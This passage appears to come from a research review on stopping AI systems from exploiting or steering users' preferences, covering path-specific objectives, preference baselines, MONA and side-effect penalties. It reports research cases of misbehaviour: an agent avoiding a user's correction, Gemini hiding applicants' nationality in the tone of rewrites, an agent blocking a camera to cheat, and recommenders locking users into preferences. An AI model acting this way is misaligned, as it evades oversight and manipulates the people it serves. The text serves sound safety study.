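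Kasirzadeh and Evans say a recommender exploits user tampering if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had not affected later preferences. The path-specific objective fits this definition because it effectively trains the system for a world where recommendations don't affect later preferences.

The developer still has to specify θ_ā, the preferences people would have had under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to do so.

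| Source of the preferences | How it works | When a developer can use it |
|---|---|---|
| A default policy | Simulate how preferences would develop if a trusted policy made the decisions | The simulation of the system and its users is good enough |
| A rule for how preferences evolve | Apply the rule to the person's current preferences | The developer knows how such preferences usually change |
| A fixed value | Use recorded preferences, such as the initial ones, for every later step | The developer can record them and expects little change |

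They consider the default policy the most principled choice and the other two rougher substitutes. The default policy corresponds to the natural-evolution baseline, and fixing the initial value gives the initial-preference baseline. An inaccurate estimate makes the system serve people less well, but the incentive to change their preferences returns only if the estimate depends, even indirectly, on what the system does.

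Accuracy is hard to achieve because experiments generally can't identify the quantity the developer needs. Suppose that good recommendations lead a user to visit a site five times a week instead of twice. More visits mean more clicks, which should count toward the score. But more visits also mean more reading, which changes the user's interests, and clicks caused by that change should not count. To calculate the score, the developer needs to know how often the user would click if they visited five times a week but had the interests they would have had from visiting twice.

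No real user is in both situations at once. A randomised trial can show the average outcome for people who visit often and for people who visit rarely, but it can't show how the two would combine in one person unless the effect plays out within a single step. In a simulation, a program can run the same user twice with the same random events and combine the results. For real users, the developer has to rely on assumptions that the experiment can't check.

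### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. If it takes the long route, the ice cream has mostly melted when the agent arrives. There is also a short route, but a person is standing on it, next to a river.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1; the episode ends | Reward 1; the episode ends |
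| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10; the episode ends |
| Push the person | Reward 0; the person is now in the river | Reward 0; nothing changes |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way, earning a total reward of 10. The path-specific agent plans as if a push would not move the person, so it calculates that the short way would stay blocked and earn nothing. It takes the long way and earns 1. The designers intend this lower reward because the reward function left out something they care about. In this simple case they could have added a penalty for pushing people, but the method is for cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty.

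If the person ends up in the river anyway, the agent takes the short path. When Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person by mistake and then used the open path, so its average reward rose to 1.43. They think this flexibility is often desirable. It arises because the agent fixes the person's position again at each decision, as a stepwise baseline would.

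With preferences, this flexibility can be a problem. Suppose a friend, not the system, turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now prefers exposure, so the path-specific system exposes him at every step, and each exposure keeps him converted. The system has no incentive to keep him that way, but he would have gone back to normal if it had done nothing. Fixing his preferences at their first-day values would prevent this, but the system would then also ignore any change of mind Bob reached by himself.

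### A test with simulated readers

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. They treated users' interests as delicate and users' loyalty, which determines how often users appear, as robust. They reasoned that a recommender may earn loyalty by giving good service but should not aim to change users' interests.

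They kept the population-based training but changed the score that decided which recommenders to copy. They calculated the score as if readers' interests had followed a default course, rather than using their actual interests. They tried all three default courses: interests under random recommendations, a rule by which each reader's interest in their favourite topic grew slightly at every step, and the readers' initial interests.

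Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in readers' interests, and the default policy did slightly better than the others. Accuracy barely changed, training took less than 15% longer, and, as intended, loyalty changed as much as before. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, seemed to work at first because it slowed learning. But it eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and the readers' interests then drifted further.

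However, interests drifted under every method, and some drift occurred even when recommendations were completely random. The simulation makes readers more interested in whatever they see, so their interests change even when nothing gives the recommender an incentive to change them. An accurate recommender causes more drift than a random one because it shows each reader the same few topics more often. Readers' interests in this simulation aren't stable, and removing the incentive prevents only the drift that came from selecting recommenders that benefited from it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and give a more worrying example, in which the posts that most interest someone would also radicalise them, so a recommender would radicalise that person even without an incentive to do so.

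Whoever decides which states count as delicate can also miss a proxy for one of them. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) warns that removing the incentive to control one variable means little if another is a proxy for it. For example, if readers with narrow tastes were also the most loyal, a recommender rewarded for loyalty might choose much the same articles as one rewarded for narrowing people's tastes.

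### Freezing a model of the user

Several earlier proposals are special cases of the path-specific objective. *Agent Incentives* (2021) suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, rather than for real clicks. If that model stays fixed, the recommender can't raise its score by changing the person, but it can still raise it by showing posts the model predicts the person will like. This proposal is the fixed-value version of the path-specific objective.

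Whether rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks removes the incentive depends on how the developer trained the model that makes the predictions. Suppose that past users clicked on more angry political posts after a week of milder ones had worked them up. A model trained on their records could learn to predict more clicks when milder posts come before angry ones, and the recommender would then show new users the same sequence. *Agent Incentives* says the model must therefore predict what users would click with their initial preferences, and suggests training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the site showed that post on its own.

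*Discovering Agents* (2022) shows that a causal influence diagram can hide this problem. Its test is whether the recommender's policy would change if people responded to recommendations differently. If the developer trained the model on ordinary click records, a change in how recommendations affect people would change the records, then the model's predictions, then the policy. The recommender would therefore be adapting to its influence on people, even though the diagram contains no path from their changed opinions to its reward. Training the model another way might remove this connection, but the diagram would look the same. *Discovering Agents* concludes that these diagrams are reliable only when the rules that determine everything except the system's decisions don't depend on one another. Farquhar and colleagues also use these diagrams to show that an incentive is absent, so their conclusions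 depend on this condition.

Kasirzadeh and Evans object that a frozen model also serves outdated tastes. If a user becomes interested in politics without any prompting from the recommender and starts clicking on the occasional political post, the recommender will keep showing very few, because the model still describes someone who isn't interested in politics. A developer could update the model from the user's later behaviour, but that behaviour partly reflects what the recommender has shown. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that nobody yet knows how to let the model follow natural changes but not those the recommender induces.

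A partial answer is a remedy for reward tampering in which a system judges future outcomes by its current reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this current-reward-function optimisation. An agent trained this way has no direct reason to change its reward function, because a later version wouldn't affect how it judges outcomes now.

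They show that an agent's response to correction depends on how it plans, using the example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, and the user corrects the mistake if the agent passes by. If the agent takes into account that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks, it avoids the user and keeps collecting them. If it plans as if its present reward function would always guide its actions, it has no reason to avoid or seek a correction. It passes the user, who corrects it, and then collects diamonds.

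A developer could apply the same idea to a recommender by updating its model of the user's tastes every night and training the recommender to plan as if the current model would last forever. The recommender would then have no incentive to shape the next model, and the model it used would be at most a day old. But each night's update would include any changes in the user's tastes that the recommender had accidentally caused that day, and over a year these could add up to a large change.

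### Learning what people want without steering the answer

Some systems start without a fixed goal and learn one from people. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) asked when such a system can influence what it learns. They call a learning process riggable if the system's actions can change which reward function it will learn on average, and uninfluenceable if what it learns depends only on facts about the world that the system can't change.

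An unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is given the goal of winning for that side. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to receive the goal of winning for the other side instead. The chance of each goal is still one half, so the process isn't riggable, but the agent will now always try to lose, which is much easier than winning.

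Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Imagine telling a system to maximise whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope an hour from now. The system could simply write its own. If it must instead maximise what someone would have written had it never been turned on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. In general, the system aims for what it would have learned under a default policy. If *h* stands for a possible course of events, the probability that the goal is R in a given world is

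P(R | world) = Σₕ P(h | default policy, world) × P(R | h)

The sum contains the default policy but not the policy the system actually follows. Farquhar and colleagues count this as another special case of their method, in which the reward function is the delicate state and a default policy determines its value.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid, where an agent asks its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. Banking gives a reward of 10, medicine gives 1, and each move subtracts 0.1. The ordinary agent gives the two careers equal weight until it asks a parent, then adopts that parent's answer. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go to the mother, so her answer counts as correct whether or not the agent visits her. The table compares the rewards the two agents learned to earn.

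| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent, by its own standard | Ordinary agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor; the agent knows | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor; the agent knows | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to collect an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoids asking because the answer would commit it to medicine, and goes straight to the money. In the third, it asks the father because he is nearer.

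The mother's answer counts as correct only because Armstrong and colleagues chose a default policy in which the agent goes to her. The designer's choice of default can influence what the agent learns, even though the agent's own actions can't. If Alice's assistant had to aim for what she would have wanted without it, someone would still have to decide whether "without it" means no help at all or help from a doctor.

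Uninfluenceable learning also limits people's control. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to decide a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent with no incentive to bias what it learns about people's preferences may still be too eager to learn them, and might forcefully interrogate people.

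Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that these solutions would work for recommenders. Everitt and colleagues' guarantee for counterfactual rewards assumes that the hidden facts about what a person wants don't affect what happens next in the environment. In a recommender, the user's hidden interests determine the next click, and without that connection the system couldn't learn anyone's tastes. Farquhar and colleagues' version avoids this objection because it allows delicate states to affect everything else, but it's still difficult to estimate what would have happened.

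### Removing later rewards from language models

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to language models in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). They train a model to maximise only the reward for its current step, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The model can still learn to take useful first steps, because the overseer rewards them, but it gains nothing from influencing the rewards of later steps. Calming Alice's worries today so that she gives higher ratings next week would bring her assistant no benefit in training. *MONA* describes the frozen user model as a special case in which predicted approval replaces real clicks entirely.

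In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide whether to grant each loan. The researchers had built the data so that knowing the nationality would improve its decisions. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its rewrites. For example, it described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and with suspicion for an English one. With MONA, it didn't learn to do this.

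The hidden signals came back when the researchers based approval on results. They had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the outcome to score the rewritten text. The model being trained then learned to influence the frozen copy. An overseer could recreate the original problem in the same way by waiting to see how satisfied Alice became before approving the assistant's advice. MONA therefore requires the overseer to judge from a forecast. The drawback is that the model can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise as good.

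MONA also doesn't prevent influence that earns reward within a single step, such as flattery. Its guarantee covers only what training rewards, so a model could still pursue a long-term plan it had picked up in some other way. In early 2025, MONA's developers thought the systems of the time probably didn't need it and recommended better monitoring first. They intended it for much more capable systems, whose strategies people might not be able to understand.

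In practice, the overseer's judgement would often come from another trained model. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested this in a small grid world from the original paper, where an agent can cheat by blocking a camera. According to the original researchers' released data, an ordinarily trained agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while an agent trained with MONA and perfect approval never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best learned approval model, the agent also never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained this agent for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may have learned too little to either do the task or cheat.

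### Limits, incentives and honest influence

Instead of removing the incentive, a developer could cap the amount of influence, as Kanwal and Tran propose. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) finds that a cap may not be enough. In its simplest example, an AI system advises a person who would choose a hard but valuable task in every round. Gaining influence over the person is worse for the adviser now but better later. On a scale where 1 is equivalent to making the choice for the person, an adviser that values each round at 0.6 times the previous one stops at an influence of one third. An adviser that values each round at 0.9 times the previous one stops at eight ninths, and at 0.99 times it stops close to 1.

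A cap that leaves room for building influence doesn't remove the incentive to build it. But if the adviser gets no bonus for approval, it has no reason to invest in influence, no matter how much it values the future. This supports removing the incentive at its source. Unlike the path-specific objective, however, a cap also covers influence that the system has by accident, so it could be reasonable to use both.

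An incentive to affect what someone thinks can also be harmless. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers a person who watches how an AI system behaves and can overrule it. One system might behave well to earn the person's trust, while another might deceive the person. The standard test for a control incentive is whether a path runs from the system's decision through the person's observations to its reward, and such a path exists in both cases. Cutting every such path would remove the reward for deception, but also the reward for earning trust honestly. An assistant trained that way would get no reward through Alice's beliefs for correcting her mistaken idea that fast food is harmless.

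## What goes wrong when initial preferences are held fixed?

The simplest way to stop a system from gaining by changing someone's preferences is to score everything it does by the preferences that person had at the start. Carroll and colleagues call this the initial-reward objective:

U_IR = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over steps t = 0 to H − 1

The initial-preference objective is the real-time objective with θₜ replaced by θ₀, the person's state of mind at the start. If Bob is normal at the start, every exposure to conspiracy theories scores −100, even those he would enjoy once converted, so the best policy never exposes him. The argument for this objective is that changing a person's preferences doesn't raise the system's score, so the system seems to have no incentive to change them.

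Some developers may already do something close to holding initial preferences fixed. In reward modelling, they train a model to predict how people would rate a system's behaviour, then train the system to maximise the predicted ratings. If the reward model reflects what a user wants at the outset and the system then trains on long simulated conversations, the user's initial preferences determine every score. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained this way for someone who initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would probably encourage those patterns, even if the user would later question them.

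### Reward lock-in

Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system. By his preferences at that point, ten steps of constant exposure earn 1,000 and doing nothing earns −1,000. The best policy therefore exposes him at every step, and he never recovers, though he would if the system left him alone. If he became normal again anyway, he would object to further exposure, but his objection wouldn't count, and the best policy would convert him again.

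Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They adapted the term from "value lock-in", the worry that advanced AI could fix the values of a whole society. In reward lock-in, a system keeps a single person in a particular state of mind while that person uses it.

In Bob's case, lock-in is a by-product, because exposure scores well in itself and also keeps him converted. But a system can also get more reward by preventing a change in preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which a robot helps a human player put onions into pots and deliver plates of soup. The player initially enjoys only delivering plates, but doing either task makes the player enjoy it more. At one point the player walks past the onions and could easily drop one into a pot. This would help the team's score, but it would also make the player keener on onions and so less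 inclined to deliver plates, the task the initial preferences favor. A robot trained on the initial-reward objective would therefore have reason to block the player's way to the pot.

This example shows a gap in the case for the objective. The objective scores outcomes by people's initial preferences, but people act on the preferences they have at the time, and their actions affect the score. The path-specific objective avoids this problem if its designer fixes preferences at their initial value, because the robot then plans as if the player's tastes could not change.

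### The reluctant poet

Even a system that serves someone's initial preferences may change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lived as a poet, he would find that he disliked it.

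The initial-reward objective scores every outcome by Derek's initial, ambitious preferences. The best policy is therefore to push him into poetry and keep encouraging him forever, even though he comes to rate his life at −10 per step. The assistant changes the preferences it was serving, because living as a poet makes Derek stop wanting that life.

In a less plausible example, the system has to change someone's preferences to satisfy the initial ones. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than the target, and so drinks only one. An AI system can raise the target to three by making Charlie anxious about dehydration. Charlie then drinks two units, as Charlie originally wanted, and the score under the initial preferences rises from −1 to 0. But Charlie is now anxious and still one unit short of the new target, and rates the same situation at −5.

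The objective doesn't limit how dissatisfied people may become. It leaves out the unhappy Derek's ratings, so the best policy would be the same if he rated his life at −10,000 per step instead of −10. The real-time objective, which did so badly with Bob, does better here because it counts Derek's later ratings, and its best policy leaves him alone.

A defender of the initial-reward objective could answer that Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, so he had already taken the unhappiness into account. This is a fair defence of encouraging him to try, but a much weaker one of pushing him to continue after he has tried it and wants to stop. Carroll and colleagues think it undesirable for an AI system to keep someone constantly unhappy for the sake of a goal that person no longer holds.

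All these examples are tiny models with numbers the researchers chose. They prove that the objective can fail in these ways, but they don't show how often it would fail with real people.

### Why asking again may not help

An obvious remedy is to update the preferences, which a developer could do by retraining the reward model every month. Carroll and colleagues analyze a system that updates at every step and always plans as if the person's latest preferences will be used to judge everything from then on. This is essentially the method Everitt and colleagues proposed to stop agents from tampering with their reward functions. The table compares the best policies with and without updating.

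| Situation | Scored by first-day preferences | Scored by latest preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, normal at the start | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Bob, converted at the start | Keep exposing him | Keep exposing him |
| Derek, before he tries poetry | Push him into poetry | Push him into poetry |
| Derek, unhappy as a poet | Keep pushing | Stop pushing |
| A new user of a news site | Show clickbait | Show clickbait |
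| The same user, disillusioned by clickbait | Keep showing clickbait | Show solid news |

Updating helps Derek and the disillusioned user because their new preferences reflect their dislike of what has happened to them. It does not help the converted Bob, who is content and asks for more of the same. Retraining can therefore correct influence that people come to resent, but it entrenches influence they come to like, including the most successful manipulation.

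Even Derek's relief may be temporary. If giving up poetry revives his ambition, the next update will lead the assistant to push him back into poetry. Updating also comes too late to prevent the first round of clickbait. A longer horizon discouraged clickbait under the real-time objective, but it doesn't help here because the system plans with the user's initial preferences, so later disillusionment doesn't count.

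Tomašev and colleagues point out that methods can assume fixed preferences in two ways. Some developers adopt one set of values as a permanent target, while others build assistants that treat the user's currently inferred preferences as the target. The second approach also ignores how the user is changing and how the assistant contributes to that change, although it looks more flexible. They add that when a system's recommendations contaminate its future training data, its users become more homogeneous and the system serves them less well.

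### Penalising change instead

Judging a system's actions by initial preferences is different from penalising it when preferences change. A heavy enough penalty would stop an assistant from pushing Derek into poetry, because that would alter what he wants. But the assistant can then gain by reversing preference changes it didn't cause.

Suppose a friend talks Alice out of her diet. An assistant that judges its actions by her initial preferences refuses to order her a burger, but it has no reason to change her mind back unless she would otherwise get burgers elsewhere. A second assistant is rewarded for her current satisfaction and penalized for any distance between her current and initial preferences. It might order the burger, but it would also have reason to argue her back into wanting salad.

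Researchers who study side effects call this problem interference and trace it to the starting-state baseline, which compares the world with how it was when the agent began. In the sushi restaurant that Krakovna and colleagues simulated, the agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal square. Taking a dish off the conveyor belt didn't help, because the agent could reach the goal in the same number of steps either way. Without a penalty, the agent left the dish alone most of the time.

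With the starting-state baseline, the result depended on how the researchers measured distance from the start. They tried three kinds of measure:

- Relative reachability penalises the agent for reducing the range of situations it could still bring about. The agent took the dish off the belt.
- Attainable utility penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. The agent again took the dish.
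- Unreachability depends only on how hard it would be to return to the exact starting state. Since this was impossible whatever the agent did, the penalty was always at its maximum and had no effect, so the agent did not interfere.

A penalty on preference shifts could fail in either of two ways. Suppose Alice's friend has changed Alice's mind. If the penalty measures how far Alice has moved from her old preferences, an assistant has reason to push her back toward them. If it registers only that she can't return to exactly those preferences, the assistant already incurs the full penalty, so changing her further adds nothing to it.

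None of the measures led to interference when Krakovna and colleagues instead compared the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. They note that the starting-state baseline works well when the agent is the only source of change. That is rarely true of people's preferences, which also change as people talk to friends, read the news and get older. *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research by Naiff and Goel (2023), sets the starting-state baseline aside after a brief discussion because the stagnation it encourages seems undesirable in the real world.

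It isn't always obvious which of the two methods a developer is using. The penalty that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested on recommenders in 2022 reduces to the initial-reward objective if the initial preferences get a weight of one and the natural ones get none, even though it sounds like a penalty on change. A true penalty on change would have to measure the distance between the preferences themselves, as Kanwal and Tran's proposed limits do.

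If Bob starts out converted, both methods favour keeping him converted. He would recover if the system did nothing, but his recovery would count as a change, so the method that penalises change favours preventing it.

### Why should an earlier self decide?

Long before anyone tried to build an answer into an AI system, philosophers asked which of a person's changing preferences should count. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) asks whether people should base their choices on their current, past or future values, or on some mixture.

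Pettigrew gives the example of Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band but has since lost that desire completely and committed herself to particle physics. Some friends ask her to join their new band on the same day that a university offers her a place to study physics. It would be strange to tell her to join the band because she used to want to. Yet if she had started using an assistant while she still wanted to be a musician, the initial-reward objective would favor her joining the band.

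Fernando's case is harder. His pension scheme offers to give 10% of his payments to effective charities once he retires, and he can't reverse the decision if he accepts. He wants to accept now, but he knows that after he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Like Alice when she asked her assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food, Fernando is trying to settle what will happen after he changes his mind. Blandine had a strong wish, but she never tried to bind herself to it. The initial-reward objective treats a commitment the same as a wish unless the reward function records the difference.

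Letting the later self decide doesn't always settle the matter either, because the later self may regret whichever choice was made. Cheragh, for example, is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

Parfit discusses two conflicting theories in *Reasons and Persons*. According to the self-interest theory, people should do whatever would be best for themselves, giving equal weight to every part of their future. Carroll and colleagues summarise the other, the present-aim theory, as the view that people should act on their present aims and give no special weight to the aims they will have later, and they say this seems broadly equivalent to the initial-reward objective.

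Following initial preferences closely resembles following the present-aim theory only at the beginning. Under the theory, the ambitious Derek may push himself into poetry, but once he hates it, his new aims count and he may stop. A system that keeps to his initial preferences is by then following his past aims, which the theory doesn't require. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that matching the theory may require a system that keeps replanning from the person's current preferences.

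Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, holds that being the same person over time consists in psychological and physical continuity, which comes in degrees. When the psychological connections between someone's earlier and later selves are weak, the later self is in some ways like a different person and is less bound by the earlier self's commitments. On this view, Alice's request to be kept away from fast food should carry a lot of weight the following week and much less after twenty years, but the initial-reward objective gives it the same weight forever.

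Pettigrew's solution is to take a weighted average of the values of a person's different selves. A short essay with the same title as the book, *Choosing for changing selves*, describes the current self as deciding on behalf of a collective that includes past and future selves. The current self has to take the values of future selves into account, though it may give its own a bit more weight. Pettigrew also thinks that past selves can have a claim, for example when the present self benefits from sacrifices they made.

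Bob's numbers show how much the weights matter. If the normal Bob has weight *w* and the converted Bob has weight 1 − *w*, the scores per step are

exposure: −100w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 200w

doing nothing: 10w − 100(1 − w) = 110w − 100

Doing nothing scores higher when *w* is above about 0.65. The initial-reward objective sets *w* to 1 if Bob is normal when he starts using the system and to 0 if he is already converted, so the result depends on when he starts. A weighted average is less extreme, but someone still has to choose the weights. Carroll and colleagues add that people who reassess the weights at every decision could make inconsistent plans. They also doubt that the weights can be cleanly separated from the preferences, since the normal Bob's low score for exposure may already reflect how little he cares about what a converted Bob would want.

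### When the system caused the change

Blandine changed her mind without any help from an AI system. An earlier self has a much stronger claim when the system caused the change. We usually trust people's later judgement because they have learned something since, but that reason is much weaker if the system chose what they would experience and stood to gain from their approval. The converted Bob's praise is therefore weak evidence that the system served him well. The normal Bob may be ignorant or prejudiced, but the system didn't cause that.

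Pettigrew made a similar point in a 2022 paper about nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had argued that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew objected that this test can mislead if the nudge manipulated people into having different preferences.

A defender of the later self can reply that outside influences shaped the earlier preferences too. Bob's may have come from his parents, advertisers or another company's recommender. If Kanwal and Tran are right that interaction helps to construct preferences, he had no untouched set on the first day. The clearest example is the case where Bob starts out converted, because the initial-reward objective then protects the result of someone else's manipulation. The choice of starting date can also hide a system's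 own influence. If a company resets the baseline each time it releases a new version of its assistant, the "initial" preferences for the third version will include the first two versions' effects on the user.

This reply refutes the idea that initial preferences are a person's true ones, but the argument for judging a system by them doesn't depend on that idea. It requires only that the system didn't shape the preferences used to judge it. To ensure this, a developer would have to record the user's initial preferences before the user encounters any version of the system, and preferably before they encounter the developer's other products.

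Earlier preferences that the system didn't influence are useful for checking whether later approval is trustworthy, but they may still be a poor guide to what the system should do. Keswani and colleagues argue that whether an AI system should follow a change of mind depends on the reason for it. If people's choices between kidney patients changed because they had worked out what mattered to them, the system should follow the later choices, but if they had stopped considering all the information, their earlier choices might be the better guide. The preferences that Bob would have developed without the system are also independent of it, so initial preferences aren't the only option even when independence is what matters.

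## Are the preferences people would have had without the AI a better standard?

Unlike people's initial preferences, the preferences they would have had without an AI system reflect changes that come from learning and growing older. The natural reward evolution is the distribution of these preferences over time under the inaction policy, and Carroll and colleagues count any departure from it as influence. Because the comparison covers the whole course of a person's preferences, an assistant can influence Alice without changing the preferences she ends up with. If she would have given up her diet in April but the assistant talks her out of it in January, it has influenced her, even though her preferences in June are the same either way.

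### Scoring actions by natural preferences

One way to turn this standard into a training objective is to score each action by the preferences the person would have had by that time:

U_NS = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The inner sum is a weighted average. Suppose that after three months without the assistant, Alice would have a 60% chance of still being on her diet. She would score a burger at −10 if she were still on it and at 5 if she weren't. Ordering one scores 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 5 = −4, so the assistant refuses to order it. The assistant can't change the weights by influencing Alice, because they depend only on the inaction policy.

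The weights also don't depend on what actually happens to Alice. If a friend's heart attack in February convinces her to eat better, the formula still gives weight to the possible courses in which the friend stayed well. A developer could take the heart attack into account, but would first have to establish that the system did not help cause it.

Natural preferences are a much better standard than initial ones when Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist. Left alone, he would be normal again by the second step, so the first step is scored by his conspiracy-theorist preferences and the rest by his normal ones. Over ten steps, constant exposure earns 100 − 900 = −800, and doing nothing earns −100 + 90 = −10. The best policy exposes him once more and then leaves him alone, for a total of 190, whereas the best policy under his initial preferences kept him a conspiracy theorist forever.

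Using natural preferences doesn't help Derek, though. Without the assistant, he would keep wanting to be a poet and never try it, so his natural preferences are the same as his initial ones. The policy that scores best still pushes him into a life he comes to dislike. The objective fixes the preferences used for scoring, but it doesn't discourage the system from changing the preferences Derek actually has.

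On the news site, the result depends on what counts as doing nothing, since the site has to show something. Carroll and colleagues choose solid news because they expect a site that ranks items by upvotes to show it by default, but they call the choice somewhat arbitrary. A user who had seen only solid news would not be disillusioned and would rate clickbait above it. The best policy by this standard therefore shows clickbait at every step, even though the real user has become sick of it. If clickbait were the default, a user who had seen only the default would be disillusioned from the second step on and would prefer news, so the best policy would switch to news.

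### Allowing no influence at all

The other objective goes back to people's current preferences but forbids the system to influence them:

maximise E[ Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], subject to P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | inaction)

The idea is that current preferences are a reasonable standard if the system can't have shaped them. The table compares the best policies under the two objectives. The row for the converted Bob comes from the calculation above, and the other rows come from Carroll and colleagues.

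| Situation | Scored by natural preferences | No influence allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, normal at the start | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Bob, converted at the start | Expose him once more, then stop | Leave him alone |
| Diana, tired on the couch | Leave her alone | Leave her alone |
| Derek, who wants to be a poet | Push him into poetry | Leave him alone |
| Charlie, who drinks too little water | Make Charlie anxious enough to drink more | Leave Charlie alone |
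| A new user of the news site | Show clickbait | Show solid news, the default |

In every row, the second objective permits only inaction, partly because the examples are so small. Most give the system two actions, one of which changes the person, so a ban on influence leaves only the other. A real assistant could book Alice's train without changing what she wants.

But the constraint requires the two distributions to be exactly equal, which an assistant that talks to people all day will hardly ever achieve. For example, a good recipe may make Alice like lentils slightly more. The constraint can also rule out outcomes that people would rate much higher. By Diana's own ratings at each moment, ten steps of nudging would score 800, compared with 100 under the constraint.

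Both objectives give up the chance for the system to help people develop better preferences than they would have developed alone. If people's preferences would naturally develop badly, the constraint requires the system to reproduce that development. For example, if clickbait is the default, the news site would have to disillusion its users because clickbait would have disillusioned them anyway. Kanwal and Tran think a no-intervention baseline is suitable for limiting manipulation but not for people whose preferences are already heading towards addiction or violence.

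### Why a system might undo its own good work

A less strict approach lets the system influence people but penalises it for each departure from what would have happened without it. Such a penalty can give the system a reason to undo its own useful effects, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their experiment, an agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back to break because it would otherwise have been penalised for every further step the vase stayed intact.

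Whether the agent offset its rescue of the vase depended on how departures from the baseline were measured. It did so under measures that counted every difference from the baseline, but not under two that counted only what the agent could no longer bring about, however long it took. Under those two, the rescue carried no penalty because the agent could always put the vase back later, so the agent had nothing to offset. This approach is less likely to help with preferences, because a system that has changed what someone wants may be unable to change it back.

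Suppose Diana's AI trainer earns a bonus of 200 points when she completes a twelve-week programme, and loses a point for every day on which her preferences differ from those she would have had without it. By the end of the programme she loves exercise, whereas without the trainer she would still have no interest in it. If she keeps loving it, the trainer loses 365 points over the following year. Once it has the bonus, it can avoid most of that loss by putting her off exercise again.

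The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because it restarts the comparison at each action. The trainer is penalized once for each nudge that makes Diana keener, and after that, her added keenness is part of the baseline. When Krakovna and colleagues used this baseline in the vase experiment, no version of the penalty led to offsetting.

The drawback is that the stepwise baseline stops penalizing a change once it has happened. If an AI nudges someone's preferences a hundred times, permanently moving them by 0.01 each time, an inaction baseline that runs from the first day gives a penalty of 0.01 after the first nudge, 0.02 after the second and so on, for a total of 50.5. It then adds another 1 at every later step. The stepwise baseline gives a penalty of 0.01 per nudge, or 1 in total, and nothing afterwards.

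It is stricter about changes that the system has to maintain. Bob recovers whenever the system does nothing, so each exposure that keeps him converted counts as a new departure. It misses changes that last on their own, such as people following conservative accounts because of X's algorithm.

Comparing an action with inaction one step at a time can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, nothing has broken by the next step, and by the time the vase lands, the agent can no longer prevent the breakage by doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate two futures in which the agent does nothing more, one from the actual state and one from the state it would have reached by skipping its last action. They compare the whole futures, so they penalize the agent for the breakage as soon as it drops the vase. To do the same for Alice, a developer would have to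 simulate her future preferences twice for every action. When the system recommended an account to follow, it would immediately be penalized for any change in her preferences that the account was likely to cause over the next few months.

### When undoing an effect is right

Some offsetting is desirable. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the door of a house to go to a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so the agent should close the door behind it.

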